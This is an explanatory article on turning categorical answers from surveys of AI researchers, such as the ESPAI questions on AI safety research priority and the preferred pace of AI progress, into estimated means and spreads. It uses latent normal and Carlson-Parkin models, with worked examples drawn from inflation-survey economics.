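# Turning AI experts' category answers into numbers: latent normal models and how to check them

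## What AI expert surveys ask in categories, and what the latent normal model assumes

Some questions in surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask for a number, such as a year or a probability. Many others ask the respondent to pick from a short list of ordered answers, such as less, the same, or more. These answers are ordinal, meaning that the categories have an order but no stated distances between them. The latent normal model is a common way to estimate the average opinion and the spread of opinions from such answers. It assumes that each expert holds an opinion somewhere on a continuous scale, that these opinions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that cut points along the scale sort them into the survey's categories. Economists have used a version of it since the 1970s to turn answers like "prices will rise" into figures for expected inflation.

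In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked researchers which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 4.8% chose much slower progress, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster.

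The most common answer is "somewhat slower". The median respondent, who is in the middle when answers are ordered from slowest to fastest, chose the current speed. But more respondents chose a faster speed than a slower one, 38.4% to 34.7%. The same five percentages could therefore accurately support a headline about slowing down, carrying on or speeding up.

### Who answers

The question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for 2024. Invitations go to people who have recently published at leading venues. Through 2022, those were the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. In the 2025 journal version of the 2023 results,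 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two.

AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round, the 2024 survey, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 19,874 invitations brought in 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. On the pace question, 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress; Portfolio does not explain the remaining 3%. The share wanting "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%.

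Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the wording has stayed almost identical from round to round, so changes in the share of respondents choosing each category rarely come from changes in the questions. She also explains that most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, to keep the survey short. This doesn't distort the shares on a single question, but it limits any check that needs the same people's answers to two questions, because fewer people answer both. In 2023, two questions that each went to half the sample at separate stages of the questionnaire would have had about 700 respondents in common, and two alternative questions at the same stage would have had none.

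### Four kinds of category question

Some questions ask for a direction. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", relative to its current priority. The options were "Much less", "Less", "About the same", "More" and "Much more". (AI safety research here means work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable.) Another item asked about the respondent's own career: "In which half was the rate of progress in your area higher?" The options were the first half, the second half or about the same. Economists call a survey built from three-way questions like this a tendency survey. The middle answer to a direction question is useful because it has a specific meaning, no change.

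Questions about degree lack that anchor. The same questionnaire presents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a powerful AI system with a badly specified goal will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and then asks, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The answers range from "No, not a real problem" to "Yes, among the most important problems in the field". ESPAI's questions about concern are also about degree, and the distance between "substantial" and "extreme" concern is unknown. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved one of those two levels of concern over the next thirty years, and Portfolio gives 83% for 2024.

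When a question asks about a likelihood or an amount, the form can print numerical bounds next to the words. AI Impacts described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years, and asked respondents, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The answers run from "Quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "Quite likely (81-100%)" in five bands of about twenty points each. The bounds are needed because the same word can cover different ranges. "Unlikely" meant 21–40% in this question, but 10–40% in a 2023 question that Grace and colleagues report, on whether people using AI in 2028 could find out the true reasons for a system's choices.

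A survey can also ask for a date by offering ranges, such as within two years, three to five years, or never. ESPAI instead asks either how many years it will take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, or how likely the event is to have happened by given years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a less similar question from a survey by Field on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Field asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The choices were never, "Eventually, but not soon", "Soon, but not as fast as possible", and building more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. These options give no years, and they mix when to build AGI with how fast to build it. "Never" is an awkward category in any date question because it can't be treated as a late date.

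### The model in one formula

The latent normal model treats all four kinds alike. It assumes that each answer reflects a latent variable, which is an unobserved opinion on a continuous scale. For the pace question, this could be the speed of progress a respondent would most like. Thresholds t₁, t₂ and so on, in rising order, divide the scale into categories, and a respondent chooses category k when the latent variable lies between tₖ₋₁ and tₖ. The lowest category has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper limit.

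If the opinions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the usual measure of spread; about two thirds of a normal population lie within one standard deviation of the mean), the expected share of category k is

pₖ = Φ((tₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((tₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

Φ is the normal cumulative function. It takes a position, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and returns the share of the population below it. Half the population lies below the mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so Φ(1) = 0.84, and by symmetry Φ(−1) = 0.16. The formula therefore subtracts the share below the lower threshold from the share below the upper one.

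The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share to a position, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Analysts need the inverse because the survey gives them shares. On the pace question, 4.8% chose "much slower", and Φ⁻¹(0.048) is −1.66, so the threshold between "much slower" and "somewhat slower" must lie 1.66 standard deviations below the mean opinion. Adding the share who chose "somewhat slower" brings the total to 34.7%, which puts the next threshold at −0.39. The same calculation gives the remaining thresholds.

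| Answer in 2023 | Share | Share up to and including this answer | Upper threshold, in standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 4.8% | −1.66 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 34.7% | −0.39 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 61.6% | 0.29 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 84.4% | 1.01 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 100% | none |

The last column is a new calculation from the shares that Grace and colleagues published. Nobody seems to have published such a conversion for an AI expert survey.

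The thresholds reproduce the five shares exactly, but a perfect fit on one question is no evidence for the bell curve. The five shares sum to 100%, so any four determine the fifth, and the model has four adjustable thresholds to match them. Any five non-zero shares would fit just as well, including shares from a field split into two hostile camps.

The calculation also leaves the mean μ and the standard deviation σ unknown. It gives only each threshold's position relative to μ, in units of σ, and stretching or shifting the whole opinion scale doesn't change the shares. To estimate the mean, the analyst needs outside information or an added assumption. The Carlson-Parkin method, which economists use for three-way answers, assumes that the two thresholds lie at equal distances on either side of zero. If the survey form prints numerical bounds, those can serve as the thresholds. This is much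 better because the data can then contradict the model, since five bands give four independent shares to explain and only μ and σ are unknown.

### What has to be true

The model assumes that the answers lie along one dimension. ESPAI's questions about concern may not meet this assumption because, as Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario may worry people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and the answers cannot separate the two. A researcher who thinks a moderate harm is nearly certain and another who thinks a catastrophe is improbable may both choose "substantial", and the model would put them in the same range of a single scale.

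The model also assumes that opinions follow a normal distribution, with one peak in the middle and equal tails that thin quickly. Many human measurements have this shape, but opinions about a contested policy may not. On the pace question in particular, one group might favour a slowdown and another acceleration, with few people in between.

The model also assumes that all respondents share the same thresholds. "Much more" safety research could mean twice the present effort to one person and ten times to another. AI Impacts gives examples for some of its answer categories. When it asks how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer "A little" comes with the example "It has come up in conversation a few times". The question about prioritising safety research has no such examples. Suppose each respondent shifts the whole set of thresholds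 up or down by a personal amount, and these shifts are normally distributed and independent of opinion. The shares would still fit the formula, but the variance behind them (the square of the standard deviation) would be the variance of opinion plus the variance of the shifts. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI would then be disagreement about what "much" means, and we could not separate the two using the shares on that question alone.

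Comparing survey rounds also requires assuming that the thresholds stay fixed over time. Identical wording doesn't guarantee this, because answers to direction questions are relative to the present, which changes between rounds. The "current speed" in October 2023 may differ from the "current speed" in December 2024. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted more or much more priority for AI safety research, and Portfolio reports 72% for 2024. If society gave the field more priority in between, this nearly flat share would mean that researchers had raised the level of priority they want.

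### Disagreement and uncertainty

In the model, σ reflects how much experts disagree, not how unsure each of them is. If a thousand experts all think the argument for an intelligence explosion has a 50% chance of being broadly correct, they all tick "About even chance". Each is as unsure as possible about a yes-or-no question, but they agree completely, so σ is close to zero. If instead half were certain the argument is right and half were certain it is wrong, the average probability would still be 50%, but nobody would be unsure and the disagreement would be about as large as it could be.

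The σ of the latent normal model measures how much opinions differ across respondents, not how uncertain each respondent is. A ticked box doesn't show how confident the respondent was. The 2022 questionnaire asks people for their "current best guesses", so the natural reading of the latent variable is a best guess, without the uncertainty around it. Among AI experts, that uncertainty is large. When ESPAI in 2023 let them spread probability over five kinds of long-run outcome from advanced AI, 64% put some on both the extremely good and the extremely bad ones.

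ESPAI's date questions initially keep each expert's uncertainty separate from disagreement between experts. One example is the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, then average the curves. The width of each person's curve shows their uncertainty, and the distance between curves shows disagreement. The averaged curve, which in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, combines the two. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If each expert's curve had a standard deviation of ten years, and the experts' mean dates also had a standard deviation of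 ten years, the averaged curve would have a standard deviation of about fourteen years. Treating that figure as disagreement alone would overstate disagreement by about 40%.

Sampling error is also distinct from disagreement among experts. The confidence band around the average HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average. The individual forecasts had not converged, and Grace and colleagues warn against reading the narrower band as a sign that experts were coming to agree.

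### Scoring the answers from 1 to 5

The usual shortcut is to number the categories from 1 to 5 and take the mean. On the pace question this gives 3.1, slightly to the fast side of "current speed". This method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it does assume that the categories are equally spaced, so that the step from "current speed" to "somewhat slower" is exactly as large as the step from "somewhat faster" to "much faster".

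Nothing on the form guarantees that the answers are equally spaced. With the equally spaced values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the mean is 0.15, in favour of faster progress. Someone might argue that people who say "somewhat slower" mean a serious slowdown, while people who say "somewhat faster" mean only a slight speed-up, and might prefer the values −3, −2, 0, 1 and 2. The mean is then −0.20, in favour of slower progress. Both sets of values keep the answers in order, and the survey recorded only that order.

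Equal spacing also fits poorly with the normal model on this question. In the table of thresholds, "somewhat slower" spans 1.27 standard deviations of the opinion scale, "current speed" 0.69 and "somewhat faster" 0.72. If opinions about pace are normally distributed and everyone shares the same thresholds, the categories are far from equal in width.

Scoring the categories can still be useful. In 2023, Grace and colleagues used two versions of the safety-research question, one with an extra example about biased AI models, and ran a Welch t-test to see whether the example had changed the answers. A t-test compares two means, so they must have converted the five categories to numbers. The difference was tiny (0.03 of a standard deviation, p = 0.564), and they pooled the two versions. They would probably have made the same decision if the numbers had been unequally spaced.

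## Turning "less, same, more" into a mean and a spread

For three-way answers, the counterpart of scoring categories from 1 to 5 is the balance statistic, which is the share answering "more" minus the share answering "less". If 10% of a panel answer "less", 20% "same" and 70% "more", the balance is 60. Economists have long reported tendency surveys this way. *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method for the Quantification of Qualitative Inflation* (Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 2005) describes how the ifo Institute in Munich polled about 1,100 experts in 90 countries four times a year on whether inflation would be higher, about the same or lower in six months. Ifo scored "higher" as 9, "about the same" as 5 and "lower" as 1, and published the average for each country. That average is the balance on a different scale, where a balance of zero becomes 5 and every additional 25 points add 1.

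A balance has no units. A respondent who expects inflation to rise by half a percentage point adds as much to it as one who expects a rise of five points, so it can't supply the expected inflation rate that economists need for their models. John Carlson and Michael Parkin published a way to calculate that rate in 1975. The econometrician Henri Theil had sketched the idea in 1952 in a paper on a survey of German firms, *On the Time Shape of Economic Microvariables and the Munich Business Test* (reprinted in 1992).

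### The calculation

L is the share of respondents answering "less", and M is the share answering "more". The latent variable is the change a respondent expects or wants, so zero means no change. The Carlson-Parkin method is the latent normal model with two thresholds, at −d and +d. Respondents whose value is below −d answer "less", those above +d answer "more", and everyone in between answers "same". So d is the smallest change a respondent would report.

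The inverse normal function turns the two shares into the positions of the two thresholds, in standard deviations from the mean opinion:

a = Φ⁻¹(L)

b = Φ⁻¹(1 − M)

The second line uses 1 − M because Φ⁻¹ needs the share of people below a point, and everyone who didn't answer "more" lies below the upper threshold. But the position of any point is its distance from the mean μ divided by the standard deviation σ, so we can also write

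a = (−d − μ)/σ

b = (d − μ)/σ

Subtracting the first of these from the second removes μ and leaves b − a = 2d/σ, which gives

σ = 2d/(b − a)

In other words, the thresholds are 2d apart on the opinion scale and b − a standard deviations apart, so dividing one distance by the other gives the size of a standard deviation. Adding the two equations instead removes d and leaves a + b = −2μ/σ. Putting in the value of σ gives

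μ = −d(a + b)/(b − a)

D'Elia (2005), in *Using the results of qualitative surveys in quantitative analysis*, omits the minus sign from the formula for the mean, so the sign is worth checking on a simple case. When more people answer "more" than "less", the mean must be positive.

Henzel and Wollmershäuser work through a panel in which 10% expect lower inflation, 50% the same and 40% higher. With d set at 0.2 percentage points for illustration, the expected change in inflation is 0.13 points. Carlson and Parkin chose d so that expected inflation would match actual inflation on average. That can't be done for a question with no observed outcome, so the results below are in units of d. A spreadsheet with an inverse normal function is enough for these calculations, and the R package *Quantification of Qualitative Survey Data* offers both the balance and the Carlson-Parkin method.

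The derivation assumes that the threshold d is the same for everyone and in both directions. Neither assumption seems to be true of consumers. Lahiri and Zhao (2015), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, used a University of Michigan survey in which households gave both a category and a number for expected inflation. They found strong evidence that thresholds differ between households, change over time and are not symmetric.

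### Two panels with similar balances

In the invented panel from the start of this section, 10% answered "less", 20% "same" and 70% "more". So a is Φ⁻¹(0.10) = −1.282, b is Φ⁻¹(0.30) = −0.524, and b − a is 0.757. The standard deviation is 2d/0.757 = 2.64d, and the mean is 1.806d/0.757 = 2.39d.

In another invented panel, 5% answer "less", 40% "same" and 55% "more", so a is −1.645, b is −0.126 and b − a is 1.519. The standard deviation is 1.32d and the mean is 1.17d. The mean is half what it was in the previous panel, although the balance fell only from 60 to 50.

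The share answering "same" explains nearly all of this. The mean opinion is 0.90 standard deviations above zero in the 10/20/70 panel and 0.89 in the 5/40/55 panel, but the standard deviation is half as large in the second panel. By assumption, the "same" band is 2d wide in both panels, so opinions must be more spread out when only 20% of people fall inside it than when 40% do. With the smaller standard deviation, a mean about 0.9 standard deviations from zero is much closer to zero.

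The effect is easier to see with the balance held at 60 throughout:

| Less | Same | More | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 62% | 1.35d | 1.14d |
| 5% | 30% | 65% | 1.61d | 1.59d |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 2.39d | 2.64d |
| 15% | 10% | 75% | 4.73d | 5.53d |
| 19% | 2% | 79% | 23.6d | 28.0d |

Whether the balance or the Carlson-Parkin mean is the better guide depends on why people answer "same". D'Elia shows that the balance is a special case of the same approach, with a flat distribution of opinion instead of the bell curve. Suppose opinions are spread evenly over a range that extends h on each side of the mean, μ, and both thresholds lie inside that range. The balance, written as a fraction, then equals μ/h, and the share answering "same" equals d/h. The balance therefore tracks the mean only if h stays constant, so anyone who relies on it must attribute a change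 in the "same" share to a change in d. The Carlson-Parkin method instead holds d constant and attributes the change to the spread of opinion.

The members of the 5/40/55 panel may agree with each other more than the members of the other panel do, or they may disagree just as much but need a bigger change before they stop calling it "the same". Both explanations fit the two panels, so we can't tell which is right from the three shares alone.

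### Applying the formulas to AI researchers

ESPAI's question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research is a direction question with five answers. AI Impacts reports that in 2022, 2% of respondents chose "much less", 9% "less", 20% "about the same", 35% "more" and 33% "much more". Merging the two answers on each side gives 11%, 20% and 68%. These add up to 99% because of rounding, and rescaling them to total 100% gives 11.1%, 20.2% and 68.7%. Then a is −1.22 and b is −0.49, so the mean is 2.33d and the standard deviation is 2.73d.

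The average respondent wanted about 23% more effort if "about the same" means within 10% of the current effort, and about 70% more if it means within 30%.

The same calculation works for other ESPAI questions. In two of them, AI Impacts asked how valuable it is to work today on Stuart Russell's problem of badly specified goals, and how hard that problem is, compared with other problems in AI. The question about whether progress was faster in the first or second half of a respondent's career needs no merging because it has only three answers. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 17% chose the first half and 60% the second, which leaves 23% for "about the same".

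| Question | Less / same / more | Balance | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety research, 2022 | 11 / 20 / 69 | 58 | 2.33d | 2.73d |
| Value of work on Russell's problem today, 2022 | 40 / 33 / 27 | −13 | −0.42d | 2.31d |
| Difficulty of Russell's problem, 2022 | 14 / 29 / 57 | 43 | 1.39d | 2.21d |
| Preferred pace of AI progress, 2023 | 34.7 / 26.9 / 38.4 | 3.7 | 0.14d | 2.91d |
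| Progress in own area, second half of career against first, 2023 | 17 / 23 / 60 | 43 | 1.72d | 2.85d |

The means and standard deviations are new calculations from the published shares, which for the preferred pace are available to one decimal place. They are not comparable between rows, because the smallest difference in difficulty that people would report is unrelated to the smallest difference in pace they would report. Within a row, though, we can compare the mean with the standard deviation. On the preferred pace of progress, the average respondent wants almost no change, but the standard deviation is about twenty times the mean, so the average describes very few respondents. In the last row, each respondent reports on a different area and a different stretch of years, so two people can give opposite answers and both be right. The standard deviation in that row therefore mixes real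 differences between research areas with differences in judgement.

Merging "more" and "much more" loses detail that is important here. A panel in which 68% had chosen "more" and nobody had chosen "much more" would also have produced a mean of 2.33d. In 2016, 35% of respondents chose "more" and 14% chose "much more". In 2022, 35% again chose "more", but 33% chose "much more". After merging, we can tell that support for a higher priority grew, but not that all of the net growth was in the strongest answer.

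### Keeping all five categories

Keeping all five answers and four thresholds doesn't change the mean or the standard deviation if the two middle thresholds stay at −d and +d. The two extra shares only determine where the two outer thresholds are. Each outer threshold is at μ + σz, where z is Φ⁻¹ of the share of respondents below it. For the 2022 safety question, "much less" ends at −3.3d and "much more" starts at 3.5d.

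To get more out of five categories, an analyst has to know or assume something more about the thresholds. D’Elia describes how R. A. Batchelor and A. B. Orr did it in 1988, for a European Commission survey that asks consumers whether prices will fall slightly, be stable, rise more slowly than now, rise at the same rate or rise more rapidly. Two of these answers have a natural centre. "Stable" centres on zero inflation, and "the same rate" centres on the current inflation rate, π. So the four thresholds are −d, +d, π − g and π + g, where g is the smallest change in the inflation rate that people would report. If z₁ to z₄ are the positions of the thresholds, from lowest to highest, the same adding and subtracting as before gives

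σ = 2π/(z₃ + z₄ − z₁ − z₂)

μ = −π(z₁ + z₂)/(z₃ + z₄ − z₁ − z₂)

Both d and g drop out, leaving the mean and standard deviation in units of π, which official statistics supply. For example, if the five shares were 5%, 15%, 30%, 35% and 15%, and inflation were 3%, consumers would expect 2.1% inflation on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points.

The ESPAI questions have only one natural centre, the present situation, so this solution doesn't work for them. Instead, we can assume that "much less" is the mirror image of "much more", with outer thresholds at −e and +e. Both pairs of thresholds then centre on zero. The inner pair gives −(z₂ + z₃)/2 as an estimate of how many standard deviations the mean lies from zero, and the outer pair gives −(z₁ + z₄)/2. We can now test the model against the data, because the two estimates should agree.

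The two values are close for 2022, at 0.85 and 0.81, but differ for 2016, at 0.55 and 0.28. Grace and colleagues give a sample of 167 for 2016, which makes the standard error of the gap about 0.09. The gap is therefore about three standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Equivalently, "much less" began at −1.9d in 2016, while "much more" began only at 2.8d. Either the 2016 opinions did not follow a bell curve or respondents did not treat the two extreme answers as mirror images, and this check can't show which.

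### Empty categories

The formulas need at least one person in every category. If nobody answers "less", a is Φ⁻¹(0), which is minus infinity. Henzel and Wollmershäuser therefore add 1/(2n + 1) to the empty category's share, where n is the number of respondents, and subtract it from the opposite category's share. This moves slightly less than half a person, so the adjusted counts round back to the original ones.

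The correction makes it possible to estimate a standard deviation, but the estimate depends heavily on the correction used. Suppose nobody answers "less", 30% answer "same" and 70% answer "more". With these shares, the estimated standard deviation is 1.32d for 20 respondents, 0.97d for 100 and 0.72d for 1,000. The mean varies less, at 1.60d, 1.49d and 1.38d respectively.

The formulas give stranger results when everybody chooses the same answer. In that case, Henzel and Wollmershäuser take 1/(2n + 1) from that category and divide it equally between the other two. If all 100 members of a panel answer "more", the mean is then about 23d and the standard deviation is nearly 9d. The unanimous panel ends up with a larger spread than any question in the ESPAI table, because a normal curve must be very wide and very far to the right to put nearly everyone above d and equal slivers in "same" and "less".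 It would be more honest to report only that everyone chose "more".

An empty "same" category makes b equal to a, and the formulas then divide by zero. The correction here moves 1/(2n + 1) into "same", half from each side. For 100 people who split 30 to 70 with nobody in the middle, this gives a mean of about 73d and a standard deviation of about 140d. A few real "same" answers don't help much, as the last row of the constant-balance table showed. D'Elia names this as a main weakness of the method, because the results become very volatile when the neutral share is small and varies. The balance doesn't have this problem because it always stays between −100 and 100.

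### Small panels

Small panels give imprecise answers even when every category is filled. Suppose one of twelve experts answers "less", two answer "same" and nine answer "more". The mean is 2.9d. If one of the two who answered "same" switches to "more", the mean becomes 5.7d. The ifo survey averaged about twelve experts per country, so Henzel and Wollmershäuser restricted their analysis to countries with more respondents, and they still had to drop some outliers or adjust for them.

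For larger panels, the delta method gives a usable margin of error. It treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate and works out how far chance variation in the shares would move the result. With n respondents, and φ for the height of the normal curve, the sampling variances of a and b and their covariance are approximately

Var(a) = L(1 − L)/(nφ(a)²)

Var(b) = M(1 − M)/(nφ(b)²)

Cov(a, b) = LM/(nφ(a)φ(b))

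and the standard error of the mean is

SE(μ) = 2d/(b − a)² × √(b²Var(a) + a²Var(b) − 2ab Cov(a, b))

For the 10/20/70 panel with 100 respondents, the estimated mean is 2.39d with a standard error of 0.51d, which gives a 95% interval from 1.4d to 3.4d. The straight-line approximation behind this interval is a bit rough here because μ is a ratio whose denominator can fall close to zero by chance. Fieller's method, which handles ratios directly, gives an asymmetric interval from 1.6d to 3.9d. The standard deviation of opinion is no more certain and could be anywhere from 1.9d to 4.4d. In the 5/40/55 panel, more people answered "same", so the denominator is larger and the interval for the mean is much narrower, from 0.8d to 1.5d.

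With 100 respondents in each panel, the balances of 60 and 50 would not differ significantly, because the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. The Carlson-Parkin means would differ significantly, because they also depend on the shares answering "same", which are clearly different at 20% and 40%. The balance does not use those shares directly. The extra sensitivity helps only if d is the same in both panels. Otherwise the method has detected a difference in how people use the word "same".

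Grace and colleagues report 263 respondents to the 2022 safety question, which gives a standard error of 0.31d for the mean and a 95% interval from 1.7d to 2.9d. Intervals like this cover only random variation in who answered, not systematic differences between researchers who respond to surveys and those who don't.

### Why three shares always fit

The three shares add up to 100%, so only two are free to vary, and the method uses both to find μ/d and σ/d. As with the five answers to the pace question, this leaves no data to test the model against, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the bell curve.

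Other distributions fit perfectly too. Economists have tried several, including the logistic distribution, which looks like the normal but has heavier tails. Here are the two invented panels under three assumptions about the shape of opinion, with the mean first and the standard deviation second:

| Assumed shape | 10/20/70 panel | 5/40/55 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.39d, 2.64d | 1.17d, 1.32d |
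| Logistic | 2.26d, 2.69d | 1.15d, 1.32d |
| Flat | 3.00d, 2.89d | 1.25d, 1.44d |

Every entry reproduces its panel's shares exactly, so the survey is no basis for preferring one row over another. The mean falls by about half or more in every row, which supports the earlier conclusion that the fixed value of d, not the bell curve, is responsible.

Experience with inflation surveys suggests the same. D'Elia argues that, among distributions with a single peak, the choice can strongly affect the level of the estimates but has little effect on when they turn up or down. Lolić and Sorić (2018), in *A critical re-examination of the Carlson–Parkin method*, compared 2,688 versions of the method on euro area data and found that changing the distribution improved forecasts only slightly, while the number of answer categories mattered much more. This is fairly reassuring for economists who want to follow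 a trend, but less so for AI surveys, which have only a few rounds and no later outcome to check the estimates against.

Henzel and Wollmershäuser justify the normal curve by the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small, independent influences is approximately normal. The theorem would apply if each expert's opinion were such a sum, but AI researchers read many of the same papers and react to the same product launches, so a few large shared influences may matter more than many small separate ones. Evidence on the actual shape has to come from something other than the three shares, such as numerical bounds printed on the form or a second question put to the same people.

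## Choosing the thresholds when the outcome cannot be observed

Under the Carlson-Parkin method, the average AI researcher in 2022 wanted society to raise the priority of safety research by 2.33d, where d is the smallest change that respondents would call "more" rather than "about the same". We need to know d to turn that into an amount. Economists have several ways to estimate d for inflation. The original one requires a record of what happened, which AI surveys mostly lack, but others require only an extra question or two.

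### Assuming that forecasts are right on average

Carlson and Parkin assumed that inflation forecasts are correct on average over many survey rounds, even if each one is wrong. To find d, the analyst calculates each round's mean in units of d, averages these means, and divides the actual average change by the result. If four rounds give means of 2d, 1d, −1d and 2d, the average is 1d. If inflation rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points over the same periods, d is 0.3 points.

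If inflation fell by an average of 0.3 points, the same division gives a d of −0.3, which puts the threshold for "higher" below the threshold for "lower". Henzel and Wollmershäuser got this result in three of the six countries where they applied the method to ifo's expert panels from 1991 to 2004. In the United States, the panel kept expecting inflation to rise in the early 1990s, when it was falling. Such forecasts can be made right on average only by reversing every answer, which a negative d does.

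| Country | d, in percentage points | d after dropping one extreme quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.27 | no extreme quarter |
| Japan | 0.72 | no extreme quarter |
| Italy | 0.65 | −8.19 |
| France | −0.61 | 1.94 |
| United Kingdom | −0.94 | −0.66 |
| United States | −0.23 | no extreme quarter |

In Italy and France, a single quarter determined even the sign of d. All 16 Italian experts expected lower inflation in July 1996. With the correction for empty categories, that quarter's mean is about −14d, large enough to dominate the average for the whole period.

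Most of ESPAI's direction questions have no outcome to use in this calculation. The questions about safety research and the pace of progress are about people's preferences, which no later event can prove right. A question about whether the cost of training a leading AI model will rise or fall next year would have an outcome, but ESPAI has run only four times. With a single round, the method would set the thresholds so that the experts' forecast matched the outcome exactly, however wrong they were.

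Henzel and Wollmershäuser also describe a method that the econometrician M. H. Pesaran proposed in 1984. Respondents say whether prices have risen, and the analyst compares their answers with official statistics to estimate how large a rise has to be before people report it, then applies the same thresholds to answers about the future. This could work for aspects of AI that somebody measures, such as the computing power behind the largest models. But a threshold for computing power would not apply to safety research, where "more" may mean something different. The method also assumes that people see the past correctly on average.

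### Asking people where their thresholds are

A more direct approach is to ask experts for their thresholds. In July 2004, ifo asked its experts for the current inflation rate, the rate above which they would tick "higher", and the rate below which they would tick "lower". Henzel and Wollmershäuser could use only 285 of the 437 replies. Some experts left blanks, 35 put both thresholds on the same side of the current rate, and 37 gave the same figure for all three. These were economic experts answering about one of the most familiar statistics in their field, so AI researchers would probably find a similar question at least as hard.

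In the usable replies, thresholds widened as inflation rose. On average, the upper threshold was above the current inflation rate by 0.27 points plus 0.15 for every point of current inflation, and the lower threshold was below it by 0.23 points plus 0.13 for every point. With inflation at 2%, an expert would tick "higher" if they expected a rise of at least about 0.6 points, but with inflation at 10% the rise would have to be about 1.8 points. Psychologists call this pattern the Weber-Fechner law, under which the smallest difference people notice grows with the size of what they are judging.

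The current inflation rate explained only 32% of the variation in the upper threshold and 39% in the lower one, so experts facing the same rate could have quite different thresholds. The evidence for symmetry was stronger. About 60% of the experts gave thresholds at equal distances from the current rate, and the two slopes (0.15 and 0.13) did not differ significantly.

Because they knew the thresholds, Henzel and Wollmershäuser could also test Carlson and Parkin's assumption that forecasts are right on average. It was reasonably accurate for Germany, France and Japan. The US panel's forecasts were 0.43 points too high on average, and the British panel's were 0.30 points too high. The assumption was therefore wrong in two of the three countries where it had produced a negative d.

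Designers of an AI survey could copy the question by asking how much society's effort on AI safety research would have to grow before the respondent would answer "more". They would have to define effort as money, researchers or something else. This can't work for ESPAI's questions about concern, because their answers have no units.

If people turn out to have different thresholds for increases and decreases, the formulas need a small change. Suppose "less" begins at −d₁ and "more" at d₂, with a and b as before. Then

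σ = (d₁ + d₂)/(b − a)

μ = −(d₁b + d₂a)/(b − a)

For example, researchers might call a 10% cut in safety research "less" but only call an increase "more" once it reached 20%. The 2022 answers would then imply that the average respondent wanted a 40% increase. With the thresholds swapped, the figure would be 30%, and with both at 15% it would be 35%. So moderate asymmetry changes the estimate, but much less than doubling both thresholds would.

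### Asking for a category and a number

We can also ask the same people for both a category and a number, then find the number at which respondents switch from "about the same" to "more". If half of those who want a 20% increase tick "more" and the other half tick "about the same", the upper threshold is about 20%.

A survey could ask a small random group for both a number and a category, then use the resulting threshold to convert everyone else's categories. If everyone gave numbers, the survey could just average them and wouldn't need a threshold. The same threshold could also convert answers from earlier rounds, provided that people's use of the words hasn't changed. This method would suit ESPAI well because the survey already sends most questions to random parts of its sample.

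How a survey asks for the category and the number affects whether the two answers can contradict each other. The University of Michigan's survey asks households whether prices will go up, go down or stay the same, and only then by how much. *Uncertainty and Disagreement of Inflation Expectations* (Zhao, 2021) explains that the second question adapts to the first answer, so nobody can say that prices will rise and then give a negative number. The Reserve Bank of India instead asks for the category and the number in separate parts of its form, so respondents can contradict themselves. *Inflation Expectations in India* (Das, Lahiri and Zhao, 2018) used this survey to check how well the two kinds of answer agree, with between 4,000 and 5,000 urban households per quarter from late 2008 to mid-2017. The two answers were positively related in every quarter, but the relationship weakened sharply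 towards the end of the period, after inflation had suddenly fallen.

The households' numerical forecasts were no more accurate than the estimates from their category answers. After 2010, the numerical forecasts averaged nearly 4 points above actual inflation, partly because 19% of all answers fell into the highest band, "more than 16%". When inflation began to fall steeply in 2013, the estimates from the category answers fell too, while the average numerical forecast stayed almost flat for another year. Das and colleagues conclude that category answers can remove some of the error in numerical forecasts, because a person who wrongly expects 30% inflation may tick the same box as one who expects 12%.

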